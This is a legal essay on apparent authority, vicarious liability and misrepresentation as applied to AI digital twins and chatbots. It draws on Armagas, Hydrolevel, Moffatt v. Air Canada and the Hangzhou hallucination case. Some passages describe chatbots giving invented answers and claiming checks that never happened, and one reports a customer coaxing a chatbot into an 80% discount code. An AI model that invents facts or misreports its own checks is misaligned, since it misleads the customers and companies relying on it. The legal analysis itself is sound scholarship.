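Mundogas, a gas trading company, was selling a ship. The Danish buyers wanted it only if Mundogas would charter it back from them for three years. Mundogas's chartering manager, Magelssen, had authority to agree to a sale but not to a three-year charter. He conspired with a broker, who offered him a share in the ship and told the buyers that Magelssen had obtained special approval. Magelssen signed the charter, at a minimum of $350,000 a month. When freight rates fell, the scheme collapsed, and the buyers' company, Armagas,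 sued Mundogas for breaking a charter that Mundogas had not known about.

The trial judge found for Armagas. He thought that Magelssen's position gave him apparent authority to report that Mundogas had approved the charter, though not to agree to it himself. The Court of Appeal reversed this, and the House of Lords agreed with the reversal. Lord Keith held that nothing Magelssen said about his own authority could help Armagas, which needed a representation from Mundogas's responsible management. He also adopted the Court of Appeal's argument that, since a principal is not bound when an agent falsely says "I have authority", it would be odd if the principal were bound when the agent falsely says "I went back and got authority".

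Seven years later the Court of Appeal seemed to accept that. In *First Energy v. Hungarian International Bank*, a company was negotiating for credit with Jamison, the senior manager of the bank's Manchester branch. Leow explains in *Attribution and Agency* that the company knew Jamison couldn't approve the credit himself. Jamison sent a signed letter, which the court read as an offer and therefore as a sign that the bank had approved the deal internally. The bank hadn't approved it, but the court held the bank to the deal. In *An agent's apparent authority*, Magrath (1993) reports Lord Justice Steyn's reasoning that a decision for the bank would defeat the parties' reasonable expectations and ignore how banks and their customers negotiate loans.

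Some lawyers doubted the decision, but *The Apparent Authority of the Unauthorised Agent* (2014) notes that the Privy Council affirmed it unequivocally in *Kelly v Fraser* (2012), a Jamaican dispute over a pension transfer. Lord Sumption's explanation, which IndiaCorpLaw quotes in *Ostensible Authority and Estoppel* (2012), makes the two cases easier to reconcile. An agent can't create authority by claiming it, but a company can organise its affairs so that junior staff who can't approve a transaction tell outsiders when the company has approved it. The usual example is a company secretary, who communicates the board's decisions without making them.

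So the twin's statement "I checked with Maria" doesn't help the supplier if he has no other evidence. It may even hurt him, because it implies that the twin needed Maria's approval, and a third party who knows of a limit can't claim to have been misled about it. A language model can also produce the statement even if no check took place. The supplier's position is much better if the company wrote to him in January that approvals would reach him through Maria's twin. He would then be relying on the company's own letter, and the company could be bound even though Maria never saw the order.

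*First Energy* would be harder to rely on without such a letter. Jamison held a senior post, and a business customer would expect to hear the bank's decisions from its branch manager. It isn't yet normal to learn of a company's decisions from the digital twin of one of its engineers, and the supplier can usually ask the engineer.

That check has to reach a person. If the supplier emails Maria to confirm and the twin also answers her inbox, he has heard from the same software twice. In the Court of Appeal's *Giwa v JNFX Ltd* (2025), a broker named Akintunde Giwa was buying dollars from JNFX, a London currency firm, through a man named Mervyn. Payments had been late, so before a $10 million trade Giwa wrote to one of JNFX's directors and got the director's own commitment to the payment date. The money never came, and the court held JNFX liable for Mervyn's deceit on that trade because its directors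 had themselves confirmed what Mervyn was telling Giwa. It ordered JNFX to pay 4.921 billion naira plus interest.

Even if the twin had authority to pass on Maria's approval, lawyers disagree about what the supplier should receive. In *Stavrinides v Bank of Cyprus* (2019), the High Court considered a disputed letter that would have written off about £3 million of a property developer's debts. The judge distinguished authority to make a deal from "conduit authority", which Sidley's *English High Court confirms high bar for reliance on apparent authority* (2019) describes as authority to communicate others' decisions. He thought someone who relied on a mere conduit could generally recover only the losses their reliance caused.

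The difference can be large. Say the order is worth $100,000 and would cost the supplier $70,000 to fill, and the company refuses to go ahead after he has spent $15,000 on materials he can't reuse. If there is a contract, he can claim his $30,000 profit plus the $15,000, or $45,000 in all. If he can claim only his reliance loss, he gets $15,000.

Leow thinks the judge was wrong. She argues that apparent authority stops the principal from denying that the agent's statement was true, and if the bank had approved the loan, then there is a loan. She admits that this leaves the puzzle of *First Energy* unsolved, but her practical argument is strong. Many people who rely on an apparent approval lose only the chance to do something else, and a reliance award would give them very little. For example, a supplier who turned away another customer because of the twin's answer might struggle to prove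 how much he lost.

### How much authority each signal supports

No court seems to have decided which features of a twin give it apparent authority. Crockford and Ryan (2025) give the example in *AI agents* of software on a company's website that offers a customer an unusual discount. They think the customer would probably take the offer as legitimate, but note that the courts haven't properly tested the idea. The grades below come from applying the older cases to Maria's twin, and run from the weakest signal to the strongest.

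| Signal | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's name, photograph or voice | A belief about whose views the twin imitates | Any commitment |
| An account at her company | Routine questions and simple facts | An order or a payment |
| Her job title | Statements and small dealings usual in that job | Unusual or very large deals |
| Earlier answers that she or the company honoured | Further dealings of the same kind and similar size | A new kind of deal |
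| An announcement by Maria | Whatever she announced, within her own authority | Powers she doesn't have herself |

A name and a face are weak evidence of authority because anyone can copy them. Hill Dickinson's *Court finds fraudster did not have apparent authority to contract* (2025) describes a sale of aircraft engines in which the buyer paid into a fraudster's account. The fraudster had no apparent authority, because that would have required a representation by the seller. Similarly, if a stranger made a twin of Maria from her public talks, its statements wouldn't bind her, even if the likeness were perfect. A company account is somewhat better evidence, because the company controls who gets one.

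Unlike a logo, a job title gives outsiders some indication of what a person may do. Mervyn wrote to Giwa as JNFX's "Head of Global Markets", from a JNFX address, and used its headed paper for a letter to Giwa's client. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note in *Court Of Appeal Finds PSP Liable For Deceitful Representations Made By Agent* (2025) that English courts have found job titles relevant in other recent cases too. But the third party has to know the title. Nothing showed that Whitehead knew Arillotta's, and Young counted that against CSX. Magelssen's title didn't help the Danish buyers either, because they knew that a man in his position couldn't normally agree to such a charter.

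If Maria's twin signs a reply "Maria, senior engineer" and the supplier doesn't know that software wrote it, he can reasonably assume what he would about any senior engineer. She can probably confirm a pressure rating, but perhaps not a $100,000 order. If he knows that a twin wrote the reply, he needs some further reason to think that the company gave the software her authority.

When a principal has honoured an agent's earlier answers, that is strong evidence of apparent authority, because the principal has already treated the agent's word as good. Lord Keith recognised this in *Armagas*, and the Court of Appeal thought his description fitted JNFX precisely, since JNFX had honoured earlier trades. RK LLP's *The cost of anonymity* (2020) describes a Privy Council case in which a man named Byington had used an intermediary, Costa, to pass on instructions for four powers of attorney. Costa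 then gave instructions that Byington hadn't authorised. The court held that Byington had accepted the risk of betrayal and couldn't shift it to the firms that followed those instructions. After four honoured dealings, Costa's use of a personal email address didn't make their reliance unreasonable. In *CSX*, a company address wasn't enough to establish apparent authority without a history of dealings.

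The third party must know about the past dealings. Magelssen had twice before signed charters beyond his usual authority, with Mundogas's approval, but the Danish buyers hadn't heard of them. So a new supplier can't rely on the company having honoured 50 of the twin's confirmations to other suppliers if it only finds out later. The past dealings must also be similar to the one in dispute. Three confirmed orders for $2,000 of bolts are poor evidence that the twin has authority to order a $100,000 pump.

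An announcement can be the best evidence, depending on its wording. "Ask my twin about valves" is enough for a colleague like Tom to treat the twin as a source of pressure ratings, but it doesn't cover orders. "My twin can confirm your orders" covers the supplier's case with respect to Maria. But her employer can object that Maria is its agent, and an agent can't enlarge her own authority by announcing it. If her job doesn't include confirming orders, her announcement binds the company no more than Magelssen's signature did. The supplier would be safer with the same announcement from the head of purchasing.

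Signals of authority also count together. Giwa could rely on a company email address, a title, headed paper, earlier trades that JNFX had honoured and emails to which the directors didn't object, so the court didn't have to decide whether any one of them would have been enough. JNFX pointed to small grey print at the foot of Mervyn's emails about who could bind the firm, but the court gave it no weight against the directors' own confirmations.

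### If Maria knew and said nothing

Maria may never have told anyone to use her twin. Perhaps she built it to draft her own replies, and a colleague passed the link to the supplier without asking her. She sees that the supplier is asking the twin about orders and does nothing. If the supplier acted on the twin's answer, he could argue estoppel, because she knew what he believed and took no reasonable steps to correct it.

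It isn't enough that Maria made the supplier's mistake possible. A judge remarked in 1787 that when one of two innocent people must suffer from a third person's act, the loss should fall on whoever enabled it. Lord Keith quoted the remark in *Armagas* but held that it needed limits, and cited a later judge who thought it far too wide where the person who enabled the act had done nothing to mislead the other. Maria's emails made the twin possible, but by writing them she didn't tell the supplier anything about who could confirm orders. Her silence is a better ground, since a short message from her would have corrected his belief.

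JNFX's directors were in a similar position when Mervyn and Giwa copied them in on emails about trades and the directors didn't object. The Court of Appeal treated their silence as part of what gave Mervyn apparent authority, and didn't need a separate doctrine. English law distinguishes apparent authority from estoppel less sharply than the Restatement does, because Lord Keith described ostensible authority as itself a form of estoppel.

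A twin's log differs somewhat from a copied email. If Maria opens a weekly summary and reads that the twin has confirmed the supplier's order, she knows about as much as the directors did. If the entry is in a list of 300 queries that she has never opened, it is much harder to say that she knew. The supplier might still argue that she carelessly caused his belief by leaving the link open to anyone.

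Timing also matters. Suppose the supplier gets his yes on Monday and buys $15,000 of steel on Tuesday. Maria reads the log on Wednesday and says nothing, and on Thursday he spends another $20,000 cutting the steel. Her silence can't have caused the first expense, though it may have caused the second. In *CSX*, a Recovery officer tried several times to call Whitehead when the invoices arrived, but he didn't call back, apparently because Arillotta had told him not to speak to her. By then CSX had already delivered the railcars. CSX would have had a much better case if she had known of the deal before delivery and said nothing.

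Maria's reasonable steps would normally be to write to the supplier and close the link. If her employer runs the twin and she can't switch it off, she can report the problem to whoever can. After that, the employer knows the supplier is relying on the twin, and it will have trouble defending its own silence.

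## American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel: liability for a false statement on official letterhead

The supplier wants a court to hold Maria's employer to an order. Someone who only asked the twin for information, and lost money because the answer was wrong, must show that somebody committed a tort and that the employer is liable for it. The US Supreme Court considered when an organisation is liable for a false statement made in its name in American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel, a case about boilers.

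### A question written to get a no

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a nonprofit that publishes engineering codes. Its codes are advisory, but by the time of the case 46 states had adopted the one for boilers. A boiler can explode if the fuel keeps burning when the water is low, so the code required a device to cut off the fuel once the water fell to the lowest visible part of a gauge. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) dominated the market for these cutoffs. A small competitor, Hydrolevel, sold one with a time delay, which kept surges in the boiling water from tripping it too early. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important M&M customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

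Justice Blackmun (1982), in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.*, describes M&M's response. John James, an M&M vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the chairman, an insurance executive named T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay was acceptable, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another M&M officer signed it. W. Bradford Hoyt, ASME's secretary for the boiler code, followed the usual routine and passed the letter to Hardin, who then wrote the reply to a letter he had helped draft. Hardin treated the reply as an "unofficial communication", so he didn't have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. Hoyt sent it on ASME stationery over his own signature, without checking it.

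According to the letter, a time delay left "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level. This was misleading, because an installer could place the cutoff high enough to allow for the delay. In his opinion for the appeal court, *Hydrolevel Corporation v. the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (1981), Judge Lumbard recounts that M&M put the letter in a booklet for its salesmen called "The Opposition-Who They Are, How to Beat Them". The salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code.

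Hydrolevel heard about the letter from a former customer and complained. In June 1972 ASME wrote back that the code didn't prohibit time delays, but customers remained wary. James admitted his part in the inquiry only in 1975, before a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel then sued ASME, M&M and Hardin's employer for conspiring to restrain trade. Before the trial, it raised $86,000 by selling everything except the lawsuit. M&M and Hardin's employer settled for a total of $800,000.

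A jury put Hydrolevel's loss at $3.3 million. The trial judge subtracted the settlements and tripled the rest to $7.5 million, because antitrust law awards triple damages. The appeals court upheld ASME's liability but found the sum grossly excessive. Hydrolevel's experts had assumed it would win 10 to 25% of a market in which it had never reached 1%. After a second trial on damages, the parties settled for $4.75 million.

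Lumbard also held that ASME should pay only for losses up to a reasonable time after the June 1972 correction, unless new evidence showed a fault in it. ASME had sent a draft of the correction to more than 300 people in the boiler market, and Hydrolevel could show the final letter to its customers. A company with a digital twin may find it easier to correct a false statement. If the software logs every query, the company can look up who received a wrong pressure rating and write to them, though it can't easily reach anyone they forwarded the answer to.

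### Liability without approval or gain

ASME argued that it should pay only if it had ratified what Hardin did or if Hardin had meant to benefit it. Blackmun, writing for five of the nine justices, rejected both conditions. ASME had given Hardin the job of answering questions about the code, so he had apparent authority to answer this one. His answer hurt Hydrolevel because ASME's reputation led readers to trust it, and they would have trusted it whether he meant to help ASME, M&M or himself.

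Blackmun also thought that a ratification rule would reward ignorance, because if ASME were liable only for what it knew and approved, it would benefit from supervising its volunteers as little as possible. Only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent such letters. It had begun to publish its replies to technical questions, and review before publication had caught errors in a few instances. An employer that never reads its twin's log could make the same argument as ASME, and that argument should fail because it would reward the employer for not supervising the twin.

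Justice Powell, writing for the three dissenters, objected that under the majority's rule ASME would be liable if a building employee stole some stationery and gave it to M&M. The objection seems wrong, because ASME had put Hardin in charge of answering inquiries, whereas it would have conveyed nothing about the thief's authority.

Powell's point about prevention is stronger. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and a determined fraudster can get past most reviews. Powell feared that ASME would stop answering inquiries and the public would lose useful safety advice. A company might likewise switch off a helpful twin. But much of his objection concerned triple damages against a nonprofit, and a business facing an ordinary tort claim would normally pay only for the actual loss.

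Chief Justice Burger agreed with the result but not the reasoning. The trial judge had told the jury to find ASME liable only if it had ratified its agents' acts or the agents had acted on its behalf, and the jury still found for Hydrolevel. Burger saw no need for a broader rule, especially since ASME had never disavowed its members' conduct.

The broader rule was new mainly in antitrust law, and *Nonprofit Associations Are Subject to Antitrust Liability*, a case comment, points out that the decision extended that law's reach. The rule was much older in ordinary tort law. In 1929 the Supreme Court held a railroad liable when an employee used a forged shipping document to defraud a customer, even though only the employee stood to gain.

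### The rule in §7.08

Under §7.08 of the third Restatement, a principal is vicariously liable, meaning liable for another's wrong, when an agent commits a tort while dealing or communicating with a third party in the principal's name, and the agent's apparently authorised acts either constitute the tort or help conceal it. Hardin's letter was itself the tort. An example of concealment is a clerk who steals a customer's deposit and then sends the customer reassuring account statements on the company's letterhead.

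The rule covers defamation as well as misrepresentation. If a personnel manager who appears to have authority to give references falsely tells another firm that a former employee stole from the till, the manager's employer is liable. The statement may also injure someone other than the person who believes it. M&M's salesmen misled Hydrolevel's customers, while Hydrolevel itself knew that its device was safe. Lumbard thought this difference could hardly matter.

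Suppose a valve maker bribes Maria, and she changes her twin's instructions so that it falsely tells customers that a rival's valves fail at 8 bar. The customers believe it because Maria's employer has told them to take technical questions to her twin. The rival loses $200,000 in sales. It has a good claim against the employer under §7.08, even though the employer knew nothing of the bribe and may have lost sales itself.

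Holding the employer liable is much harder if Maria did nothing wrong and the software made up the 8 bar figure. Hardin knew what he was doing, and Lumbard called his conduct essentially a fraud. Software can't commit a tort, so there is no tort to attribute to the employer under §7.08 unless a person was at fault. The same is true if a competitor with no help from inside the company words a question to Maria's twin to get a damaging answer, much as James and Hardin did. The competitor may be liable for how it uses the answer, but Maria's employer would be liable only if it or its staff had been careless.

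### Fraudulent, negligent and innocent misrepresentation

Lawyers classify false statements by how honest and careful the speaker was. A misrepresentation is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, or claims a confidence or a basis for it that he knows he lacks. It is negligent if he believes it but hasn't taken reasonable care to get it right, and innocent if he has been both honest and careful.

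Suppose Maria tells a contractor that a valve can take 10 bar. She commits fraud if she has just read 6 bar in the test report, or if the rating is wrong and she says she has checked the report when she hasn't. If she misreads the report because she is in a hurry, she is negligent. If the laboratory printed the wrong figure and she had no reason to doubt it, her mistake is innocent.

An innocent misrepresentation doesn't usually lead to damages in tort, but a buyer may be able to cancel a contract if an important false statement led him to make it. Under §552C of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a seller can also owe the buyer the difference between what he paid and the value of what he received, even if the seller was careful. Not every state accepts that rule.

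Most wrong answers from twins will probably raise the question of negligence. Under Section 552 of the same Restatement, someone who supplies false information to guide others in their business is liable if he fails to use reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it and the recipient justifiably relies on it. The rule applies only if he supplies the information in the course of his own business or in a matter in which he has a financial interest. It would normally cover a company that gives customers free technical answers to help sell its products, but not an engineer talking about valves at a party.

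The section limits who may recover. The claimant must be the person the speaker meant to guide, or one of a limited group that the speaker meant to guide or knew would get the information from the recipient. The loss must also come from the transaction the speaker had in mind or a very similar one. In *Glanzer v. Shepard*, a 1922 New York case, a seller of beans hired public weighers, who gave the buyer a certificate that overstated the weight. The buyer could recover the overpayment because the weighers knew he would use the certificate to work out the price.

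In the original example Tom spent his employer's money, and the employer can't be vicariously liable to itself. But suppose Tom is an outside contractor who asks Maria's twin about the valve, then buys 200 of them from a dealer for $60,000 and installs them. If Maria's employer let contractors ask the twin such questions, Tom is in the group the employer meant to guide. A stranger who relies on the answer two years after Tom posts it on a trade forum probably isn't in that group. Tom also couldn't recover if he relied on the same answer to buy shares in the valve maker, since that is a different kind of transaction.

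Tom would still have to show carelessness, perhaps by proving that an employee loaded an outdated file into the twin or that nobody checked its answers against the records before contractors could use it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal found the airline careless in a similar way over its chatbot. Tom's claim would be weaker if the employer had tested the twin thoroughly and had no reason to expect the error. But a company that knows language models make things up would have difficulty arguing that a made-up rating was unforeseeable.

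Tom's own carelessness could also limit what he recovers. Under the Restatement, a recipient who was negligent in relying on negligently supplied information recovers nothing, but many states now reduce the award instead. Carelessness matters less if the statement was fraudulent, because someone who relies on a fraudulent statement of fact generally has no duty to investigate it unless the falsehood is obvious.

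If Tom sells the valves for $20,000 and spends $5,000 removing them, he would recover $45,000 under §552B, less any reduction for his own carelessness. He would not recover the benefit of the bargain he thought he was making.

### Scope of employment

Under the American Law Institute's §7.07, an employer can also be liable for a tort that an employee commits within the scope of employment. That scope includes assigned work and conduct under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Liability under §7.07 thus depends on the employee's work and aims, whereas §7.08 depends on what an outsider could reasonably believe.

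This distinction decided whether a law firm's partners had to pay in a Massachusetts case about another false letter. A finance company, Kansallis, wanted a lawyer's opinion before going ahead with a loan. A partner named Stephen Jones arranged for a fraudulent one on the firm's letterhead, and Kansallis lost more than $880,000. It couldn't collect from Jones, so it sued his four partners, who had known nothing about the fraud.

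Justice Fried (1996), in *Kansallis Finance Ltd. v. Fern*, explained that Kansallis could hold Jones's partners liable in either of two ways. If Jones had apparent authority to issue the letter, they were liable even if he had acted entirely for himself. If he had no such authority, they could still be liable if he had been doing the firm's kind of business and had meant, at least in part, to benefit the firm. The jury found no apparent authority, and there was no evidence that Jones meant to help the firm, so the partners won on the common-law claims.

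Fried thought apparent authority suited cases where the victim chose to deal with the agent, as a borrower or customer does. Someone hit by a delivery van usually does not know or care who the driver works for, so scope of employment is a more natural test.

Hardin would probably have fallen outside §7.07, because he was serving M&M's interests and not ASME's. With twins, §7.07 may often be the more useful section. Tom, for example, has never heard of the employee who loaded the outdated file, so he can't claim that he relied on her apparent authority. But she was doing her assigned work, and if her carelessness makes her liable for his loss, her employer is liable too. For the bribe, the rival needs §7.08, because Maria was acting for her own gain.

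The two tests overlap enough for courts to confuse them. In *Drew v. Pacific Life Insurance Company* (Pearce, 2021), the Utah Supreme Court faulted a lower court for applying the scope-of-employment test when the relevant statute referred to actual and apparent authority. But it ruled that the firm that sold the insurer's policies had apparent authority, although the firm's contract with the insurer forbade it to make unapproved promises about any policy.

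### When the twin answers where Maria would

Many digital twins play a role like Hoyt's in the ASME letter. He put a familiar name and letterhead on an answer he hadn't checked, and readers took it as ASME's. Hardin had treated the answer as unofficial, but that gave readers little protection because it still went out in ASME's name.

Suppose customers send technical questions to a support address at Maria's company, and for years she has replied with numbered notes that end in her name and job title. The company then connects her twin to the address, and the notes keep the same numbering, layout and signature. A customer who receives number 412 would reasonably believe that it is as official as number 411, and the company is responsible for that belief because it chose the channel and kept the format. As in *Kidd*, a private instruction, such as an internal policy that treats the twin's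 notes as drafts, wouldn't help the company.

In *CSX*, Recovery only gave Arillotta an e-mail address, but Maria's company has gone further by putting the twin where the company has long given official answers to the same kind of question. If the twin instead replies from a separate page marked "experimental, check with an engineer", the customer has been told not to treat the answer as final.

Small departures from the usual form can also matter. In the Kansallis litigation, the jury found that Jones lacked apparent authority, but the judge, who decided one claim himself, found the opposite. *Kansallis Finance Ltd. v. Daniel J. Fern* (Coffin, 1994) upheld both findings as reasonable. The partners had let Jones use the stationery freely and had no procedure for clearing opinion letters. But the signer's name wasn't on the letterhead, and the letter wasn't signed in the firm's name, as such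 letters usually are. Kansallis's lawyer had asked Jones to change "I" to "we", so she evidently knew it mattered whether the firm stood behind the letter.

A note signed "Maria's digital twin" is unusual in a similar way, so a careful customer might ask whether the company stands behind such notes.

Courts usually require proof of reliance, but *How the Apparent Agency Tort Doctrine Came Apart* explains that they often waive it when a patient sues a hospital over an independent doctor's negligence. In *Cefaratti v. Aranow*, a patient alleged that a surgeon had left a sponge in her abdomen, and Connecticut's highest court accepted that the hospital could be liable if it had held him out as its agent or employee. A customer who uses a company's support page may also assume that whoever answers works for the company. But courts developed the relaxed rule for hospitals, so the customer would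 do better to keep the company's email directing them to the page as evidence of reliance.

### Facts, opinions and guesses about Maria

A misrepresentation claim requires a false statement of past or present fact, such as a pressure rating. Opinions and predictions are harder to base a claim on, but they often imply facts. If an engineer recommends a valve, a customer who knows less than she does can usually assume that she holds that opinion, has some basis for it and knows of nothing that plainly contradicts it. An English judge remarked in 1885 that a person's state of mind is itself a fact.

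| Answer from Maria's twin | What a listener may treat as a representation |
|---|---|
| "The valve is rated for 10 bar." | The rating |
| "Maria approved this drawing on 3 May." | Her approval and its date |
| "I think brand A is better." | That Maria holds this opinion and has a basis for it |
| "Maria would probably choose brand A." | That her records support the guess, but not that she has chosen |
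| "Brand A will be cheaper by June." | That there is some present basis for the forecast, but not the future price |

The third and fourth answers may come from the same calculation. The software infers from Maria's frequent preference for brand A that she would prefer it again. If it states this in the first person, it turns a guess about Maria into a report of what she thinks. A customer who believes that Maria wrote "I think brand A is better" can fairly take it as a fact that she holds that opinion. If she has never considered brand A, the statement is false even if brand A is excellent, though the customer would then have trouble showing a loss.

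If the customer knows he is talking to a twin, he might reasonably take the same words as a guess, especially on a question Maria has never faced. But if the company has told him that the twin gives Maria's own views, it has encouraged him to treat the guess as a report of what she thinks.

Someone who predicts an event can also conceal facts. The couple in the Utah case, LaMar and LaRene Drew, bought life insurance because the selling firm told them that they could resell the policies for a large profit after two years. Nobody could have known the resale price. But the Drews alleged that the firm had also failed to tell them facts that were already true, that there were significant risks and that it was illegal to sell a policy mainly for resale. If Maria's twin predicts that a valve will last ten years while her files record three failures in the first month, a customer can complain about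 the undisclosed failures before the ten years are up.

M&M's question to ASME was also partly about what somebody thought, since it asked whether it was "the intent" of the code that the cutoff work immediately. The reply described that intent, but Lumbard still treated the reply as a misrepresentation because Hardin had knowingly misstated the code. Blackmun left open what would happen if a committee gave a good-faith interpretation reasonably supported by safety concerns. Tom might likewise ask Maria's twin what she meant by "cleared for service" on a drawing. The twin can report any explanation she gave in an e-mail, and Tom may treat that report as a statement of fact. Otherwise, the twin can only guess and should say so.

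## Moffatt v. Air Canada and the Hangzhou ruling: two chatbots, two results

When software generates a false answer, there may be nobody like Hardin who knew it was false, so the claimant needs another reason for the company to pay. A Canadian air passenger won on such a reason in 2024, but a Chinese man who sued a chatbot's developer in 2025 lost, even though the chatbot had offered him 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong.

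### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. According to the chatbot, passengers who had "already travelled" could still apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for a partial refund within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded requests made after the trip. An employee conceded, however, that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

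Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes quickly and informally. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) records the airline's main argument that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The airline gave no reason, but Rivers took it to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The famous phrase about a separate entity is therefore his paraphrase. The airline's argument as he reports it was even weaker, since it would also have excused the company for whatever its human staff told passengers.

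Rivers answered that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. This let him avoid agency law, because the question of apparent authority doesn't arise when an airline publishes wrong information itself, such as an incorrect departure time in a printed timetable.

Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements in Canadian law.

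| What Moffatt had to prove | What Rivers decided |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care | It did, as a company providing a service to a consumer |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy |
| Air Canada was careless | It had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site less accurate than another |
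| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare |

The finding of carelessness has the weakest support. Air Canada offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers didn't know how the airline had built or tested it. He based the finding on the airline's failure to explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, which is a point about reliance rather than carelessness. Air Canada also claimed that its tariff (its standard terms) protected it, but didn't produce the relevant part. A better-prepared airline might have won on either point.

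Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The award seems to be $20 too low, because he made two $10 errors in adding up the fares. It is roughly what Moffatt would have received if the chatbot's answer had been true. But Moffatt could have got the lower fare by applying before the flight, so the award also fits the rule that damages should undo the effects of the false statement. The case therefore doesn't help settle the dispute in *Stavrinides* over which measure a court should use.

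Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as a small step beyond earlier cases about preprogrammed automated tools. The step may have been even smaller, because Moffatt used the chatbot about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and an employee may well have written the chatbot's incorrect sentence. Rivers's reasoning would also cover a generative chatbot, but he didn't have to consider an answer that no human had composed. His decision also doesn't bind any court.

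### Apparent authority as another route

Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that apparent authority would have led to the same result. A business that puts a chatbot in an official customer-service role under its own brand leads customers to believe that the answers come from the business. Customers can't see the software's instructions, but the business can test and supervise it. This argument for apparent authority is stronger than CSX's, which relied only on an e-mail address.

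A court would have to stretch apparent authority to cover software, a step Rivers's approach avoids. The doctrine could still help a claimant, because it can support a contract claim. If the chatbot had apparent authority to state the terms on which Air Canada sold tickets, Moffatt could have argued that the 90-day refund was one of those terms, and would not have had to prove carelessness.

Hinojosa's other example shows a limit of the argument. According to a social media post, a customer of a small British business spent an hour persuading its chatbot to offer a discount and keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot generated a coupon code. The checkout system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Hinojosa thinks the customer's conduct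 makes this an easier case, and that seems right. Someone who has pressed a chatbot for an hour and seen the checkout reject the code can hardly believe the owner wants to sell at that price. A customer who got a 10% code at the first request would have a much better claim.

Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) goes further and argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. On this view, if a company would be liable for inaccurate summaries by human writers, it should be liable for those by software. The comparison helps claimants less than it seems to, because a company isn't automatically liable for every mistake its human writers make.

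Consumer regulators may not need agency law. Katie Hass, director of Utah's Division of Consumer Protection, said in KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* that "the chatbot did it" will not excuse a deceptive practice in the state. She compared it to the old excuse that a salesperson had gone off script.

### A promise of 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou case began when a man surnamed Liang, who was helping with a sibling's application, asked a general-purpose chatbot about a vocational college in Yunnan, in south-west China (Li, 2026, *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*).

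The fullest account is Zhejiang Legal Daily's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026). On 29 June 2025 the chatbot gave Liang wrong information about one of the college's campuses. When he objected, it repeated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. After Liang pasted in admissions information from the college's website, the chatbot conceded the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

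The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the court announced on 29 December that the judgment had already taken effect. The January 2026 date in Ivy Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, a commentary from the law firm Gowling WLG, therefore can't be right. The court had not published the judgment by February, so outsiders know its reasoning mainly from that announcement and from the legal press.

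The court first found that the chatbot couldn't make a promise of its own, because in Chinese law only a human being, a company or another organisation can express an intention that has legal effect. The court added that software can't be a company's agent, representative or messenger either.

The court also gave three reasons why the promise was not the developer's. First, the developer had not used the model to set or convey an intention to pay. Second, ordinary social expectations and business customs gave Liang no reasonable basis for relying on a randomly generated promise. Third, the developer had never indicated that it was willing to be bound by the model's output. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* summarises this as a finding that the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on its behalf.

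These reasons are close to the American test for apparent authority, so Liang would probably have lost this part of his claim in the United States as well. They also suggest that a company would be bound when it uses software to convey its own intention. A hotel that sets its booking software to offer rooms at $90, for example, would be bound by that price whether or not software can have intentions.

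The wrong information about the campus was a separate matter, and Liang had to prove fault because the court classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product. The court thought that a general chatbot has no specific use to check its quality against, that its answers are not normally very dangerous, and that its developer can't foresee or control each one. It also worried that liability without fault would hold back the industry.

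The court then held that developers owe their users a duty to screen strictly for illegal content, to warn conspicuously that answers may be wrong, with more direct warnings when a lot is at stake, and to take the measures for accuracy that are usual in the industry. It found that this developer had done enough. The developer had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen, and it used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents before composing an answer.

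Liang also failed to prove any loss. He claimed to have missed a chance to apply and to have spent money checking the answer and pursuing his rights, but he offered no evidence. The court found that the wrong answer had not really affected the decision about where to apply, which is consistent with Liang having caught the mistake and argued with the chatbot about it. His claim would have failed on this ground even if the developer had been careless.

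### How far the two rulings conflict

Both decisions reject the idea that a chatbot is a legal person responsible for its own answers, and both hold a company liable for wrong information only if it was at fault.

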